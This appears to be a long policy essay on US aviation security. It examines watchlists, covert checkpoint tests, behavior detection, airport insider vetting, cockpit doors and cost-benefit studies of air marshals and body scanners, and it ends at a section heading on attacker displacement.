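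This is fairly good evidence against the claim that somebody put Gabbard on the list for political reasons, since the agency had little reason to protect the previous administration, but it does not show that every other match was proper. It also makes the program look rather crude, because the booking details had more to do with the person who bought the ticket than with the passenger.

Noem's complaint that Quiet Skies never stopped an attack is weak on its own, since the same could be said of most airport measures. The program's cost is a better reason for ending it, especially if the agency could not show that its rules identified dangerous travelers more often than chance.

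### Secrecy and new uses

The government's case for secrecy is that telling suspects they are on a watchlist may alert them to an investigation. They might change their phones, destroy evidence or stop meeting other suspects. A group could also use the information to pick members who are not on the list. Publishing the evidence behind a listing might expose an informant.

These are good reasons to keep an investigation secret, but weaker reasons to refuse to confirm a no-fly listing to someone an airline has just turned away. Random screening partly hides who is on the selectee lists, because travelers who aren't listed can also find "SSSS" on a boarding pass. But if one trip in 100 led to random screening, the chance of being picked on three trips in a row would be one in a million, so a frequent traveler on a list would soon become suspicious.

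Officials also point to the people watchlists keep out. According to Fox News, Gabbard said intelligence from the National Counterterrorism Center had stopped more than 10,000 people with connections to terrorism from entering the country in 2025. Officials count visa revocations, arrests, deportations and investigations as "denied access," so the figure is not a count of people stopped from boarding planes. It also doesn't measure how many of them planned an attack.

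The figure also reflects a change in whom the government calls a terrorist. After President Trump designated drug cartels as terrorist organizations, the center added more than 85,000 identities linked to the cartels to the database that feeds the watchlist. *12,000 suspected terrorists anticipated at US border in 2026* (Giaritelli, 2026) reports that border officials were on course to encounter 12,292 known or suspected terrorists in 2026, mainly because of those designations. Keeping cartel members out may be worthwhile, but their numbers are a poor measure of the danger to airliners.

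Complaints about weak evidence continued. In January 2026, Senate Republicans alleged that the FBI had put an air marshal's wife on a watchlist because of an anonymous tip about the January 6 protest, and that the government then watched her for more than two years (Washington Examiner, *FBI put Catholic school teacher on terrorist watch list after unverified tip*, 2026).

The regulation that set out Secure Flight's purpose described it as a counterterrorism measure, but the TSA has since used the program to help immigration enforcement. The agency gave immigration authorities records on more than 31,000 travelers, which led to more than 800 arrests between the start of Trump's second term and February 2026, according to internal data that Reuters reviewed (Newsmax, *ICE Arrested Over 800 Using TSA Security Tips*, 2026). Reuters could not determine how many of the arrests took place in airports.

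In July 2026 a watchdog group released the agreement between the TSA and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), according to ABC News' *Federal immigration authorities targeting airports for arrests* (2026). *How TSA passenger screening became an immigration enforcement tool* (Figueroa, 2026) reports that the agreement let the government use passenger data in more ways and raised questions about the TSA's testimony to Congress.

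Name matching is much better suited to immigration enforcement than to finding terrorists. The government already knows the names of many people with deportation orders, and far more of them fly than terrorists do. About one in 39 of the records shared with ICE led to an arrest, a rate that no terrorist watchlist could approach at an airport. The TSA had asked passengers for their dates of birth partly to keep them from being mistaken for terrorists, but the same information now helps immigration officers find them.

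## What the checkpoint catches: covert tests, rare threats and insiders

A watchlist cannot stop someone the government has never heard of. In *Frustrated Travelers*, John Roth, then the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, told senators that intelligence agencies had either not known of or had misjudged the great majority of people who commit terrorist acts, so officers have to screen every passenger in some way (Roth, 2016). His auditors had recently tested checkpoint screening and found that it performed badly.

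### The undercover tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) sent investigators through checkpoints at 21 airports and reported in March 2006 that they had carried parts for explosive devices past the officers. The British liquids arrests and the new limits on bottles came five months later. Congress asked for another round of tests, and GAO investigators working in pairs tried again at 19 airports between March and July 2007.

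The investigators found instructions in public sources, spent less than $150 on parts, and used the TSA's published rules to work out how to hide them. Tests at a national laboratory showed that the main device could severely damage an airplane. GAO counted a test as successful, meaning the checkpoint had failed, if the investigators got the parts through and onto a flight without a challenge from an officer. It did not publish a failure rate.

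At one airport an officer took away an investigator's medicated shampoo because the bottle had no label and "could contain acid". A prohibited liquid for an incendiary device went through the same checkpoint unnoticed. Another investigator put coins in his pockets to make sure he would get a second search. The officer used a hand wand and patted him down but found none of the prohibited items.

Most officers seemed to be following procedure. They generally enforced the limit on liquids, but the investigators had found a weakness in the policy by reading public information about it, and retraining officers would not have fixed that. Privately employed screeners did no better or worse than the government's. GAO suggested sorting passengers into lines by risk and buying machines that could find concealed parts. The TSA accepted the suggestions in principle and admitted weaknesses in its staff,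 procedures and technology. PreCheck and the body scanners later did roughly what GAO had suggested.

The best-known result leaked in June 2015. ABC News reported that testers from the inspector general's office had got mock explosives or banned weapons through in 67 of 70 attempts, and officials confirmed the figures to CNN, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *TSA administrator reassigned after screeners fail security tests*. When one tester set off an alarm, officers patted him down but missed the fake explosive taped to his back, according to Business Insider's *TSA failed to detect mock explosives and weapons 95% of the time*. That test evidently counted as a failure even though officers had stopped him.

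Roth (2015) told Congress that the tests covered eight airports, not the dozens the press reported. If the 70 attempts were independent, three catches would be consistent with a true detection rate of about 1 to 12 percent. Any rate in that range is terrible, but the estimate applies only to the items and hiding places the testers used, which are secret.

Jeh Johnson, then secretary of homeland security, would not confirm the number, according to GBH's *Head of TSA reassigned after tests reveal security failures* (2015). He said such figures "never look good out of context", as quoted in Gephardt Daily's *TSA Chief Reassigned After Airport Screeners Fail 95 Percent of Security Tests*. He also reassigned the TSA's acting head and ordered new procedures, retraining for all officers and retesting of the equipment.

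A year later Roth said the TSA was examining its weaknesses honestly "for the first time in memory". It had drawn up 22 major corrective actions, and 21 were still open. Some of the tightening probably made lines longer. The TSA had been sending randomly chosen passengers through the lighter PreCheck lanes without assessing their risk. It expected such methods to save work, so it had planned to cut screeners. After the auditors objected, it stopped one form of the practice. In the summer of 2016 it had fewer screeners and more passengers than before.

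The inspector general's office ran another round of covert tests in 2017 with mock knives, guns and explosives, according to Fortune (2017). *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) cites a source who said that screeners, equipment or procedures failed more than half the time. Asked whether the rate was 80 percent, the source replied, "You are in the ballpark." CBS put the failure rate at more than 70 percent, according to FOX 11's *TSA agents routinely fail security tests, federal probe finds*. The TSA accepted the findings and promised to carry out eight classified recommendations. Members of Congress pressed it to install CT scanners faster.

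Kerley and Cook's source called the result an improvement on 2015. If both leaked figures are right and the tests were equally hard, detection rose from about 5 percent to about 20 percent, which is still poor. But nobody outside the government can tell whether the tests were equally hard.

DHS Office of Inspector General (2019) reported that all four of its covert tests since 2014 had found vulnerabilities. One of them covered the screening of checked bags, which Roth said had not improved since 2009 despite an investment of more than $550 million. The office's 2025 tests led to the dispute over shoes.

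### What a failure rate can show

Some of the covert testers had no special expertise, although defenders of the checkpoint sometimes say that testers are experts who know exactly how to beat it. GAO's investigators did prepare carefully. But Roth said the 2015 tests used ordinary auditors "without any special knowledge or training", and an unnamed source said the 2017 testers were secretaries and administrative workers, according to Security Sales & Integration's *TSA Fails Deplorably in Latest Undercover Airport Security Tests*. Unlike real attackers, the testers had no reason to be frightened, because they would not go to prison if caught, and this gave them an advantage.

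The TSA makes a better argument about its own covert tests, which it says look for weak points in the system and are "not a test of how good our officers are". A tester who targets suspected weak points will get through more often than someone who packs a weapon without much thought, so 95 percent is not the chance that a given banned item will reach the gate. But a competent attacker would look for weak points too, and the argument depends on the agency fixing what it finds. GAO's *Transportation Security* (2008) concluded that the TSA could do more to fix the weaknesses its testers found. In 2019 GAO credited the agency with better tests but said it still needed to address vulnerabilities.

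Covert tests also don't measure deterrence. Suppose officers catch each armed person with probability *d*, independently, and a plot fails if they catch anyone. A team of *n* gets through with probability

(1 − *d*)ⁿ.

At the 20 percent detection rate suggested by the 2017 leak, a lone bomber has a four in five chance of getting through. A team of five, the number of hijackers on three of the September 11 planes, has only about a one in three chance of getting all its members through. At 5 percent detection, the team's chance is about three in four. Even a checkpoint that misses most weapons may therefore discourage plots that need several armed people, while doing much less against one person with a bomb.

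Since June 2015, anyone considering an attack has been able to read that 67 of 70 fake weapons got through. If a high detection rate were the main deterrent to bombers, this news should have been very dangerous. Yet none of the bombs in the eight plots described earlier went through an American checkpoint, before or after the leak. Perhaps would-be bombers distrusted the figure, or feared the police more than the X-ray machine. The simplest explanation is that very few people in the United States both want to blow up an airliner and can make a working bomb.

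### Why people miss what they seldom see

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures of everyday objects, a rough imitation of a baggage X-ray. The volunteers missed about 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30 percent when only one picture in 100 did.

People who rarely find anything stop looking sooner, and they need stronger evidence before they say yes. There is some logic in the second habit. Let *p* be the share of bags that contain a threat, *F* the cost of searching a harmless bag and *M* the cost of missing a threat. To keep the total cost of errors low, an officer should search a bag only if its image is more likely to come from a dangerous bag than from a harmless one by a factor greater than

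((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (*F* / *M*).

The first term is 1 if half of all bags contain a threat, 99 if one bag in 100 does, and about ten million if one in ten million does. The enormous harm from missing a bomb should bring the threshold back down. But officers see a needless search annoy a passenger and lengthen the line many times a day, and almost none of them will ever see the result of missing a bomb.

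Other psychologists objected that many of the volunteers' misses were hasty key presses, and found that the effect shrank when people could correct their answers. Hasty key presses probably explain part of the effect, but Wolfe's group later found it in newly trained TSA officers too.

The TSA tries to offset the rarity of real threats with threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and the officer then learns that the threat was fake. Officers therefore see threats regularly and find out at once when they have missed one, and supervisors can use the recorded results.

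Wolfe's volunteers did well when half the pictures contained a target, but no airport could project a fake bomb into half its bag images without stopping the line. With a fake in one bag out of 100, officers would see targets as rarely as the volunteers did when they missed 30 percent. Projected images also don't help officers with pat-downs.

Rarity alone can't explain the 2015 results either, since a 30 percent miss rate is far below 95 percent. Those tests were meant partly to evaluate the body scanners' software, which marks suspicious spots on a generic outline of a person. If the software marks nothing, even an alert officer has little reason to search. Roth blamed both technology and human error for the vulnerabilities his office had found.

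### Thousands of guns

Officers find many real weapons. By the TSA's count, they found 6,678 firearms at checkpoints in 2024, or roughly one for every 135,000 passengers, and about 94 percent were loaded. More recent figures for single airports look similar. Miami's officers found 85 guns in a year, 82 of them loaded, according to Fox News' *Noem touts TSA success after thousands with terror links barred from flights* (2026).

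Very few of these guns seem to have been connected to terrorism. Police in Pittsburgh had dealt with 24 guns at checkpoints in 2026 by November 11, and they were particularly worried about people forgetting what was in their bags, according to Shore News Network's *Guns Keep Popping Up at Pittsburgh Airport Security With Five Incidents* (2026). Two travelers stopped there that month were in trouble for lacking a concealed-carry permit. The TSA eagerly publicizes the guns it finds, so the public would probably have heard if one had belonged to a hijacker.

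The guns are still worth finding. A loaded pistol in a cabin can go off by accident, or a drunk passenger can use it. But this benefit comes from the metal detectors and X-ray machines that airports had before 2001, and finding guns is weak evidence of how well officers would find a bomb.

The gun count also can't be used to calculate the detection rate, because nobody knows how many guns officers miss. If they caught only 20 percent, as the 2017 leak might suggest, passengers would have carried about 27,000 other guns onto planes in 2024. The true number is probably much lower, because a pistol is dense metal with a familiar shape, and someone who has forgotten about it hasn't tried to hide it. Officers may therefore be fairly good at catching careless people but poor at catching careful ones, in which case the gun finds and the covert test results could both be accurate.

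### Looking for nervous passengers

The TSA has also looked for attackers rather than weapons. From 2007 it stationed behavior detection officers at airports to watch for signs of stress, fear or deception and pick out passengers for extra screening. In principle this measure is very general, because a bomber may look frightened whatever he is carrying.

In 2013 GAO examined the evidence behind the TSA's behavior detection program. Reviews covering more than 400 studies had found that people who try to spot deception from behavior do about as well as chance, or slightly better. TSA officers also picked out passengers at very different rates at different airports, which suggested that they were applying the same list of signs differently. GAO recommended limiting the program's funding until the TSA had better evidence.

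The department cited its own study, in which behavior detection found high-risk passengers more often than random selection did. GAO thought the study's design was too weak to support that conclusion. The TSA then revised its list of signs, and in 2017 GAO found no valid evidence for 28 of the 36 on the new list.

None of this proves that attackers behave normally. But airports are full of people who are afraid of flying, late for a plane or worried about being searched, and signs they share with a bomber are of little use for finding him.

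### Getting around the checkpoint

Someone who works at an airport may not need to beat the checkpoint. Mechanics, cleaners and baggage handlers have badges that let them reach planes and luggage without an escort. One such worker was suspected in the Metrojet bombing. The main protection is a background check, which has the same weakness as a watchlist.

The inspector general's office had also tested these defenses in 2012, when its covert testers found that people without clearance could get to aircraft and checked bags, according to Roth. CBS News' *Holes exposed in TSA terror watchlist* reported that a 2015 audit found 73 airport workers whom the TSA had cleared because it lacked access to the watchlist data that would have flagged them.

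On November 4, 2026, the office published an audit of how airports and the TSA had vetted workers between October 2018 and March 2025. Some workers had received badges before the TSA finished vetting them. Biometric Update's *TSA moves toward FBI national security checks as audit exposes identity failures* describes one who got a badge in November 2023. Sixteen days later the TSA told the airport not to issue it, but the airport left the badge active until May 2024.

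The TSA failed to enforce its own rules at about 20 airports, according to *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds* (Newhouse, 2026). One case of noncompliance lasted 1,082 days, or nearly three years. Auditors compared 457 workers' records at five airports with the TSA's data and found mismatches in names, badges and levels of access. One worker needed access to a secure area, but the TSA's system listed him as needing access only to a public one. Such errors could lead the TSA to check the wrong person.

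The worker who kept the badge for months had not shown enough proof of the right to work in the United States, which doesn't suggest a planned attack. But the badge stayed active after the TSA had objected to it, and the same failure could have let a dangerous person keep one. The government redacted the number of mismatched records, so the public can't tell whether they were a handful or most of the sample.

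The TSA blamed data entry by airports and their contractors, and problems during technology upgrades. It also said it was getting fuller criminal records from the FBI. Those records may help with workers who have a criminal past, but they will not help recover a worker's badge if the airport has ignored the TSA's notice. Years earlier, a DHS Office of Inspector General audit had found airports giving badges to people whose checks were incomplete.

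## What a life saved costs: cockpit doors, air marshals, scanners and lost flights

Checkpoints, watchlists and background checks are meant to keep attackers off the plane. If they fail, a hijacker still faces a locked cockpit door, the crew and the passengers. Reinforced doors cost airlines roughly $40 million a year, while air marshals and body scanners have each cost about a billion dollars a year or more. Several studies have examined how much safety this money buys.

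### How each measure stops a hijacker

American airlines had to fit reinforced cockpit doors on more than 6,000 planes by April 2003. The doors have to withstand small-arms fire, shrapnel and attempts to force them open, and crews have to keep them locked. Buying and installing each door cost $30,000 to $50,000, according to Stewart and Mueller's 2008 report, *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*.

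The cockpit door protects against more than one kind of plot, since every hijacker who wants to steer the plane has to get past it. It works because pilots no longer have instructions to cooperate with hijackers, so they have a strong reason to keep it shut whatever happens in the cabin.

But pilots have to eat, rest and use the toilet, so the door opens during many flights. A 2011 study by RTCA, a body that develops technical standards for aviation, found that a trained and armed team could conceivably take over the cockpit within seconds of the door opening. After that, the door would protect the hijackers. *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* (Stewart and Mueller, 2013) describes one remedy, a light secondary barrier that costs $10,000 to $30,000 and that the crew puts in place before anyone opens the door. United fitted barriers to all 500 of its planes in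 2004. Some airlines had crew block the way with a galley trolley, but in trials against trained attackers, crew without a barrier did not do well enough. In 2023 the FAA made barriers compulsory on new airliners, but not on those already in service.

The Federal Flight Deck Officer program trains volunteer pilots to carry guns and defend the cockpit, and about one pilot in ten belonged to it in 2008. An armed pilot costs about $15 per flight and an air marshal about $3,300. Both figures come from the head of the armed pilots' association, who had an interest in the comparison, but the marshal figure seems plausible. At that rate, the marshals' total cost of $1.2 billion a year means they were on at most about 4 percent of flights. Outside estimates were below 5 percent, though a former director of the service insisted it was "more than 5%".

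Marshals usually sit in first class, where they can watch the cockpit door. By the time of the 2008 report, they had made 59 arrests, none related to terrorism. Their best-known action came in 2005, when they killed an apparently deranged but unarmed passenger at a Florida airport.

Passengers can help stop a hijacker at no cost, and they are on every flight. When a man with wooden stakes tried to reach the cockpit of a Qantas plane in 2003, he stabbed two flight attendants, and two passengers were hurt while restraining him. But the RTCA study did not count on passengers in an attack through an open cockpit door, because they need time to understand what is happening. They may also hesitate if they expect a marshal to act. Schneier has suggested other ways a hijacker might succeed, such as choosing a nearly empty plane, carrying a baby to look harmless, or claiming to be a marshal.

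Locked cockpit doors and passenger resistance work better together. A locked door gives passengers the minutes they need to organize, and a hijacker who tries to break through it makes his aim clear to everyone on board.

### The captain outside the door

On March 24, 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525, flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit, and his co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked him out. The door had a keypad with an emergency code, in case the pilots passed out. Someone inside could override the code, so that a hijacker couldn't get in by forcing a flight attendant to reveal it. The captain knocked and tried to break the door down. Lubitz flew the plane into the French Alps and killed all 150 people on board. In 2013, a captain on a Mozambican airline had locked out his co-pilot and crashed the plane in Namibia, killing 33 people.

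A cockpit door strong enough to keep out a hijacker also keeps out a rescuer. Its designers chose to trust the person inside, which was reasonable after September 11 but disastrous on these two flights. American airlines already had a flight attendant enter the cockpit whenever a pilot left it. European regulators recommended the same after the Germanwings crash, but later let airlines decide. A second person might talk a pilot out of crashing the plane or open the door, and the practice costs almost nothing.

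### Dividing the cost by the lives

Stewart and Mueller's 2008 method needs only three numbers. If *C* is a measure's yearly cost, *R* the fraction by which it reduces the risk, and *D* the yearly deaths expected without the new security measures, then

cost per life saved = *C* / (*R* × *D*).

For *D*, they assumed that without the measures added since 2001, terrorists would repeat September 11 once every ten years, killing an average of about 300 people a year. They concede that an estimate near zero is defensible, since hijackers had killed nobody within the United States in the years before 2001.

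To find *R*, Stewart and Mueller guessed that intelligence, screening and everything else that happens before boarding cut the risk by half. They divided the other half equally among the door, the people on board and the marshals, which gave each 16.67 percent. Marshals can only help on flights they take, and they were generously assumed to be on 10 percent of the planes that hijackers would choose, which lowered the marshals' share to 1.67 percent.

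On these assumptions, cockpit doors cost $40 million a year and save 50 lives (0.1667 × 300), or $800,000 per life saved. Air marshals cost $900 million in 2008, including the revenue airlines lost on the seats marshals occupied, and save five lives a year on the same assumptions, or $180 million per life saved.

American agencies compare such figures with the value of a statistical life, the amount they are willing to spend for each death they expect a measure to prevent. The Department of Transportation used $3 million at the time of the report and about $13.7 million in its guidance for 2024. For terrorism, Mueller and Stewart cite research for the Department of Homeland Security that recommends about $7 million in 2013 dollars, or perhaps twice that because people dread terrorism more than car crashes. The cost per life saved is below all of these values for cockpit doors and above all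 of them for air marshals.

The marshals' cost per life saved has a precedent in regulation. In the same dollars, the 1989 federal ban on asbestos cost about $182 million per life saved, although an appeals court overturned most of it two years later. At the other extreme, smoke alarms could save a life for about $200,000. Working alarms in every home would save about 890 people a year. At that rate, the marshals' $900 million could pay to save all 890 and leave more than $700 million.

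The two prices are rough estimates, because *R* and *D* are guesses. The comparison between doors and marshals is much more reliable. Marshals cost 22.5 times as much as doors and, on this method, save a tenth as many lives, so each life they save costs 225 times as much, whatever *D* is.

The formula also leaves out deaths that a measure causes. The two crashes in which pilots locked colleagues out of the cockpit killed 183 people, or about eight a year since the door deadline in 2003. Subtracting eight from the 50 lives that American doors supposedly save each year raises the cost per life to about $950,000, which is still low. This overstates the harm from American doors, since both crashes happened on foreign airlines. But the 50 lives saved, unlike the 183 deaths, are a guess. If terrorists would have repeated September 11 only once every 60 years, the doors would save about eight lives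 a year, roughly as many as these crashes took.

### How many attacks would justify the cost

Deaths are only part of the damage. The September 11 attacks may have cost close to $200 billion, including the harm to the wider economy. In the fuller method, a security measure is worth having if its expected benefit exceeds its cost:

*p* × *L* × *R* > *C*,

where *p* is the number of attempts per year and *L* is the loss from a successful attack. Because nobody knows *p*, the 2013 paper turns the question around and asks how large it would have to be. A measure breaks even when

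*p* = *C* / (*L* × *R*).

Stewart and Mueller set *L* at $50 billion for one hijacked plane flown into a major target. They assumed that each of eleven security layers before boarding had a 10 percent chance of stopping the plot. On the plane, they assumed a 5 percent chance for passengers, 10 percent for the crew, 1 percent for police officers who happen to be aboard, and 75 percent for the cockpit door. Multiplying the chances of getting past each layer gives the hijackers about a 7 percent chance of success. Stewart and Mueller then calculated how much of this risk barriers, armed pilots or marshals would each remove.

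The table adds body scanners, with figures from *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Advanced Imaging Technology Full Body Scanners* (Stewart and Mueller, 2011), which uses an average loss of $26 billion for a bombing. The last column is the loss divided by the yearly cost.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Cut in risk, in percentage points | Attempts needed to break even | Pays if it prevents one disaster every |
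|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary barriers | $13.5 million | 5 | One every 185 years | 3,700 years |
| Armed pilots | $22 million | 2 | One every 45 years | 2,300 years |
| Barriers, twice the budget for armed pilots, a quarter of the marshals | $357.5 million | 6 | One every 8 years | 140 years |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | 1 | 2.4 a year | 42 years |
| Body scanners | $1.2 billion | 7.5 | One every 20 months | 22 years |

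Barriers and armed pilots look like bargains. Stewart and Mueller suggest the combined package as an alternative, but most of its cost is the $300 million still spent on marshals. By their figures, that money cuts the risk by only about 0.02 percentage points. Without any marshals, the package would break even at one attempt every 50 years instead of every eight. They keep some marshals so that the government can send them to particular flights when it learns of a threat. That reason is sensible, but the formula doesn't account for it.

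Preventing an attack that would otherwise have succeeded saves the full $26 billion, so scanners pay for themselves if they prevent one such attack every 22 years. Stewart and Mueller write that scanners must "deter or foil more than one otherwise successful attack every two years", but the rate in their formula counts every attempt, including the nine in ten that other obstacles would stop anyway.

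Scanners might be worth the money. In the 2011 paper, they stop about three quarters of the bombers whom everything else misses, so they would break even if bombers would otherwise bring down a plane from an American airport about once every 17 years. Nobody had done so in the 25 years before scanners arrived, but that period is too short to rule out such a low rate. The case for scanners is weaker because the GAO doubted that they would have found the underwear bomb, and a similar charge that the BBC set off in a grounded airliner did not breach the fuselage. After allowing for uncertainty in the losses and the scanners' performance, the paper found that there would have to be between 1.6 and 3.3 attempts a year to be 90 percent sure that scanners were worth the money.

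Air marshals also do worse on the easier test. To break even, they need to prevent one disaster every 42 years, but they would be on only about a tenth of planes, so hijackers would have to get past every other security measure roughly once every four years. Nobody has flown a hijacked airliner into a building since 2001. Even allowing for the few attacks marshals might have stopped, 25 years without such an attack rule out a rate above about one every seven and a half years. If an attack would cost $100 billion, though, marshals would break even at one every eight years, and 25 years is not quite long enough to rule out that rate.

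### The whole system, one obstacle at a time

The most ambitious of these studies, Stewart and Mueller's *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks* (2018), considers a terrorist group that nothing has deterred from trying to carry a bomb aboard as a passenger. It counts 18 obstacles to the attack, two of which are not security measures: a 35 percent chance that the bomb fails and a 50 percent chance that the plane survives the explosion. Together the obstacles stop 93 percent of attempts. A lone bomber, who would probably build a worse bomb, has about a one in 50 chance of succeeding.

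The strength of the plane lowers the bomber's chance of success by 6.9 percentage points, more than any security measure does. Checkpoint screening, including the officers who check documents, lowers it by 3.5 points, and resistance from people on board lowers it by 2.8. Measured in percentage points, each measure looks less important than it is. If the checkpoint caught nobody, the share of plots stopped would fall only from 93.1 to 90.1 percent, but the bomber's chance of success would rise by more than two fifths.

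Stewart and Mueller assume 0.15 attempts a year, or one every six or seven years, and a loss of $25 billion if one succeeds. On those assumptions, the risk that remains after all 18 obstacles amounts to about $260 million a year, and no further measure against these bombs could be worth more than that. An Israeli system, with interviews for every passenger and marshals on every flight, would cost roughly another $90 billion a year in the United States. It would cut the bomber's chance of success from about 7 percent to between 2 and 3 percent. That is a real improvement, but the cost would far exceed the benefit, even though some of the money would also protect against hijackings.

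By the same method, a dollar spent on air marshals prevents two cents of bomb damage. Behavior detection returns five cents, intelligence 12, the checkpoint 15, the no-fly list 31, dogs 44, and the FBI and police 69. Only PreCheck, which saves money, and resistance by passengers and crew return more than a dollar. The analysis still rates the police and the dogs as acceptable under a looser test from British workplace safety, by which a measure can be reasonable even if it costs up to three times its benefit.

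The 15 cents for the checkpoint depends on a questionable division of its budget. Stewart and Mueller charge half of the $3.5 billion to hijackings, then set aside half of the remainder for deterrence, whose benefits they leave out. But the government can't buy these functions separately. Closing the checkpoint would save the whole budget and lose all the benefits, including any deterrence, and attempts would probably become more frequent than one every six or seven years.

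However, their estimate of how well the checkpoint works may be too generous. They assume it stops 30 percent of these bombers. If the 2015 covert tests were a fair guide and the true figure is 5 percent, the return on checkpoint spending falls to about four cents on the dollar. They also suggest that private screening, which a House committee report found 42 percent cheaper, would raise the return to nearly 40 cents. That seems to be an error, since cutting the cost by 42 percent would raise the return from 15 cents to only about 26.

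### Time in line and deaths on the road

Security also takes passengers' time. Two months after September 11, the TSA set a goal that 95 percent of passengers should wait no more than ten minutes. *An assessment of the impacts of inspection times* reports that in 2005 waits exceeded ten minutes about 6 percent of the time, and 14 percent at major airports during the morning peak. If each of the 907 million people screened in 2025 lost ten minutes, together they would have lost about 151 million hours. At an illustrative $40 an hour, that time would be worth $6 billion, more than half of the TSA's budget. The 2018 study estimates that PreCheck's easier screening benefits passengers by up to $3 billion a year, more than ten times its estimate of all the remaining risk from bombs brought by passengers.

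Some people respond to delays by not flying. *On the Impacts of September 11th on Intercity Passenger Travel* modeled travelers' choices on three intercity routes, where air travel had a market share of about 32 percent. The model predicted that this share would rise to 41 percent if average inspection time fell to about an hour, and to 46 percent if it fell to half an hour.

*The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2007) also measures the effect on air travel, using ticket data. Airports began screening all checked bags at different times in 2002, and the study compares passengers starting their trips at an airport with passengers changing planes there, who were not screened again. Fear of terrorism should have affected both groups, but only the first group shrank when baggage screening began, by about 6 percent overall and 9 percent at the 50 busiest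 airports. The drops were larger on short trips, where driving is a realistic alternative. Replacing private checkpoint screeners with federal ones had little effect.

The airlines lost about $1.1 billion in revenue. More than 100 people probably died on the road because they or others drove to avoid the inconvenience, according to a rough calculation in the paper's manuscript. The 2011 scanner paper cites the same research for an estimate of 500 or more deaths a year. The figures may differ because they cover different periods, since the research used quarterly data, but the gap is too large to put much weight on either.

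If *d* is the number of extra road deaths a measure causes each year, the formula becomes

cost per life saved = *C* / (*R* × *D* − *d*).

When *d* is larger than the number of lives saved on planes, the measure kills more people than it saves, and spending less on it would not help. A hundred road deaths a year would cancel the benefit of saving a plane with 300 people every three years. But the number of road deaths depends on how airports screen bags. In 2002 many passengers had to carry their bags to a separate machine. By the end of 2003, seven airports had put the machines behind the check-in counter, and their passengers lost no time. The estimate from 2002 and 2003 is therefore a poor guide to the effect of baggage screening today.

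After September 11, fear of flying led some people to drive instead, and the resulting road deaths should not count against airport screening. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this switch killed about 1,600 Americans in the year after the attacks, and Bosveld gives the same number in *How Terrorism Paranoia Killed 1,600 Americans in 2002*. In *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009) attribute 327 extra driving deaths a month in late 2001, and perhaps 2,300 in all, to travelers' response to the attacks. If visible security measures calmed some of those travelers enough to fly, they may even have saved lives on the road, which is the best argument for reassurance in the first months after an attack.

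### How far the numbers have to move

The results of these studies all depend on guesses, so the table shows how wrong a guess would have to be to change the answer. The rows for doors and marshals use a limit of $10 million per life, the upper end of the range in the 2008 report. The other rows show the point at which benefits equal costs. The rows for barriers and armed pilots start from the 2008 assumption of one attack a decade, and all the rows below them start from the 2018 figure for bombings.

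| Measure | Verdict | Figure used | Figure that reverses the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit doors | Worth it | Cuts risk by 16.67% | Less than 1.33% |
| Air marshals | Not worth it | Cuts risk by 1.67% | More than 30% |
| Secondary barriers | Worth it | One attempt every 10 years | Fewer than one every 185 years |
| Armed pilots | Worth it | One attempt every 10 years | Fewer than one every 45 years |
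| Body scanners | Not worth it | One attempt every 6 to 7 years | More than one every 20 months |
| Checkpoint | Not worth it | One attempt every 6 to 7 years | More than about one a year |
| No-fly list | Not worth it | One attempt every 6 to 7 years | More than about one every 2 years |
| FBI and police | Not quite worth it | One attempt every 6 to 7 years | More than about one every 4½ years |

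Cockpit doors and barriers would pass the cost test even if the estimates were very wrong. Air marshals would have to reduce risk 18 times as much as estimated to pass. A modest error could change the result for the police, and under the looser British test the no-fly list would pass if attempts were only slightly more frequent than assumed.

The estimates of risk reduction are rough guesses. In 2018 Stewart and Mueller converted verbal judgments such as "probably not" and "almost certainly not" to 25 percent and 5 percent, so a total of 93.1 percent sounds much more exact than it is. The 2013 paper gives passengers only a 5 percent chance of stopping a hijacking, although it suggests they may be the strongest deterrent. The TSA has analyzed how much body scanners reduce risk, but it classified the analysis. Harper, Mueller and Stewart (2013) complained about this in *Passenger Screening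 Using Advanced Imaging Technology* and argued that the agency could publish such an analysis without helping terrorists.

Multiplying the layers together also assumes that they fail independently. Stewart and Mueller reply that bomb-sniffing dogs work equally well whether or not a marshal is aboard, and that halving the success rate of every layer before boarding lowers the total only from 93.1 to 85.6 percent. But halving each rate doesn't capture what happened on September 11, when several layers failed together because they shared a wrong assumption. Suppose that in one hijacking attempt out of ten, every layer except the marshals fails at once. The marshals' contribution would then rise from 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, and they would break even at 1.5 attempts a year instead of 3.6. They would still not be worth their cost, but a cheap measure that works when every other layer has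 failed would become much more valuable.

Nobody can measure deterrence well, but its maximum value can be estimated. If hijackers make one attempt every ten years, have a 7 percent chance of getting past the other layers of security, and cause a $50 billion loss when they succeed, the expected loss is about $330 million a year. Air marshals could save no more than that even if they deterred every hijacker, and they cost $1.2 billion a year. They would be worth the cost only if they deterred every hijacker and each successful attack did as much damage as all of September 11, about $200 billion. This argument is less useful for the checkpoint, because nobody knows how many people would attempt an attack if it closed.

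A government might reasonably care more about one disaster that kills 3,000 people than about 3,000 separate deaths. Officials normally count the two equally, and doubling the value of a life for dreaded risks departs only modestly from that practice. If there were one attempt every ten years, officials could justify the marshals only by treating the losses from a hijacking as about 36 times worse than they are. To justify the checkpoint, they would have to treat the losses as about seven times worse, which is within the range that British safety regulators accept in some circumstances. In other work summarized in the 2018 paper, Stewart and Mueller modeled a very risk-averse official who expects only one attack a century, and found that even this official would be slightly more likely to cut the marshals than to keep them.

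## Whether attackers move to another method

The cost studies assume that attackers stick to a fixed plot, such as seizing the cockpit or carrying a bomb, and that each measure stops some share of them. But attackers can respond to a new rule by changing the weapon or the target, which researchers call displacement. The value of a rule against one method depends largely on how often they do this.

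### The gap to the next best method

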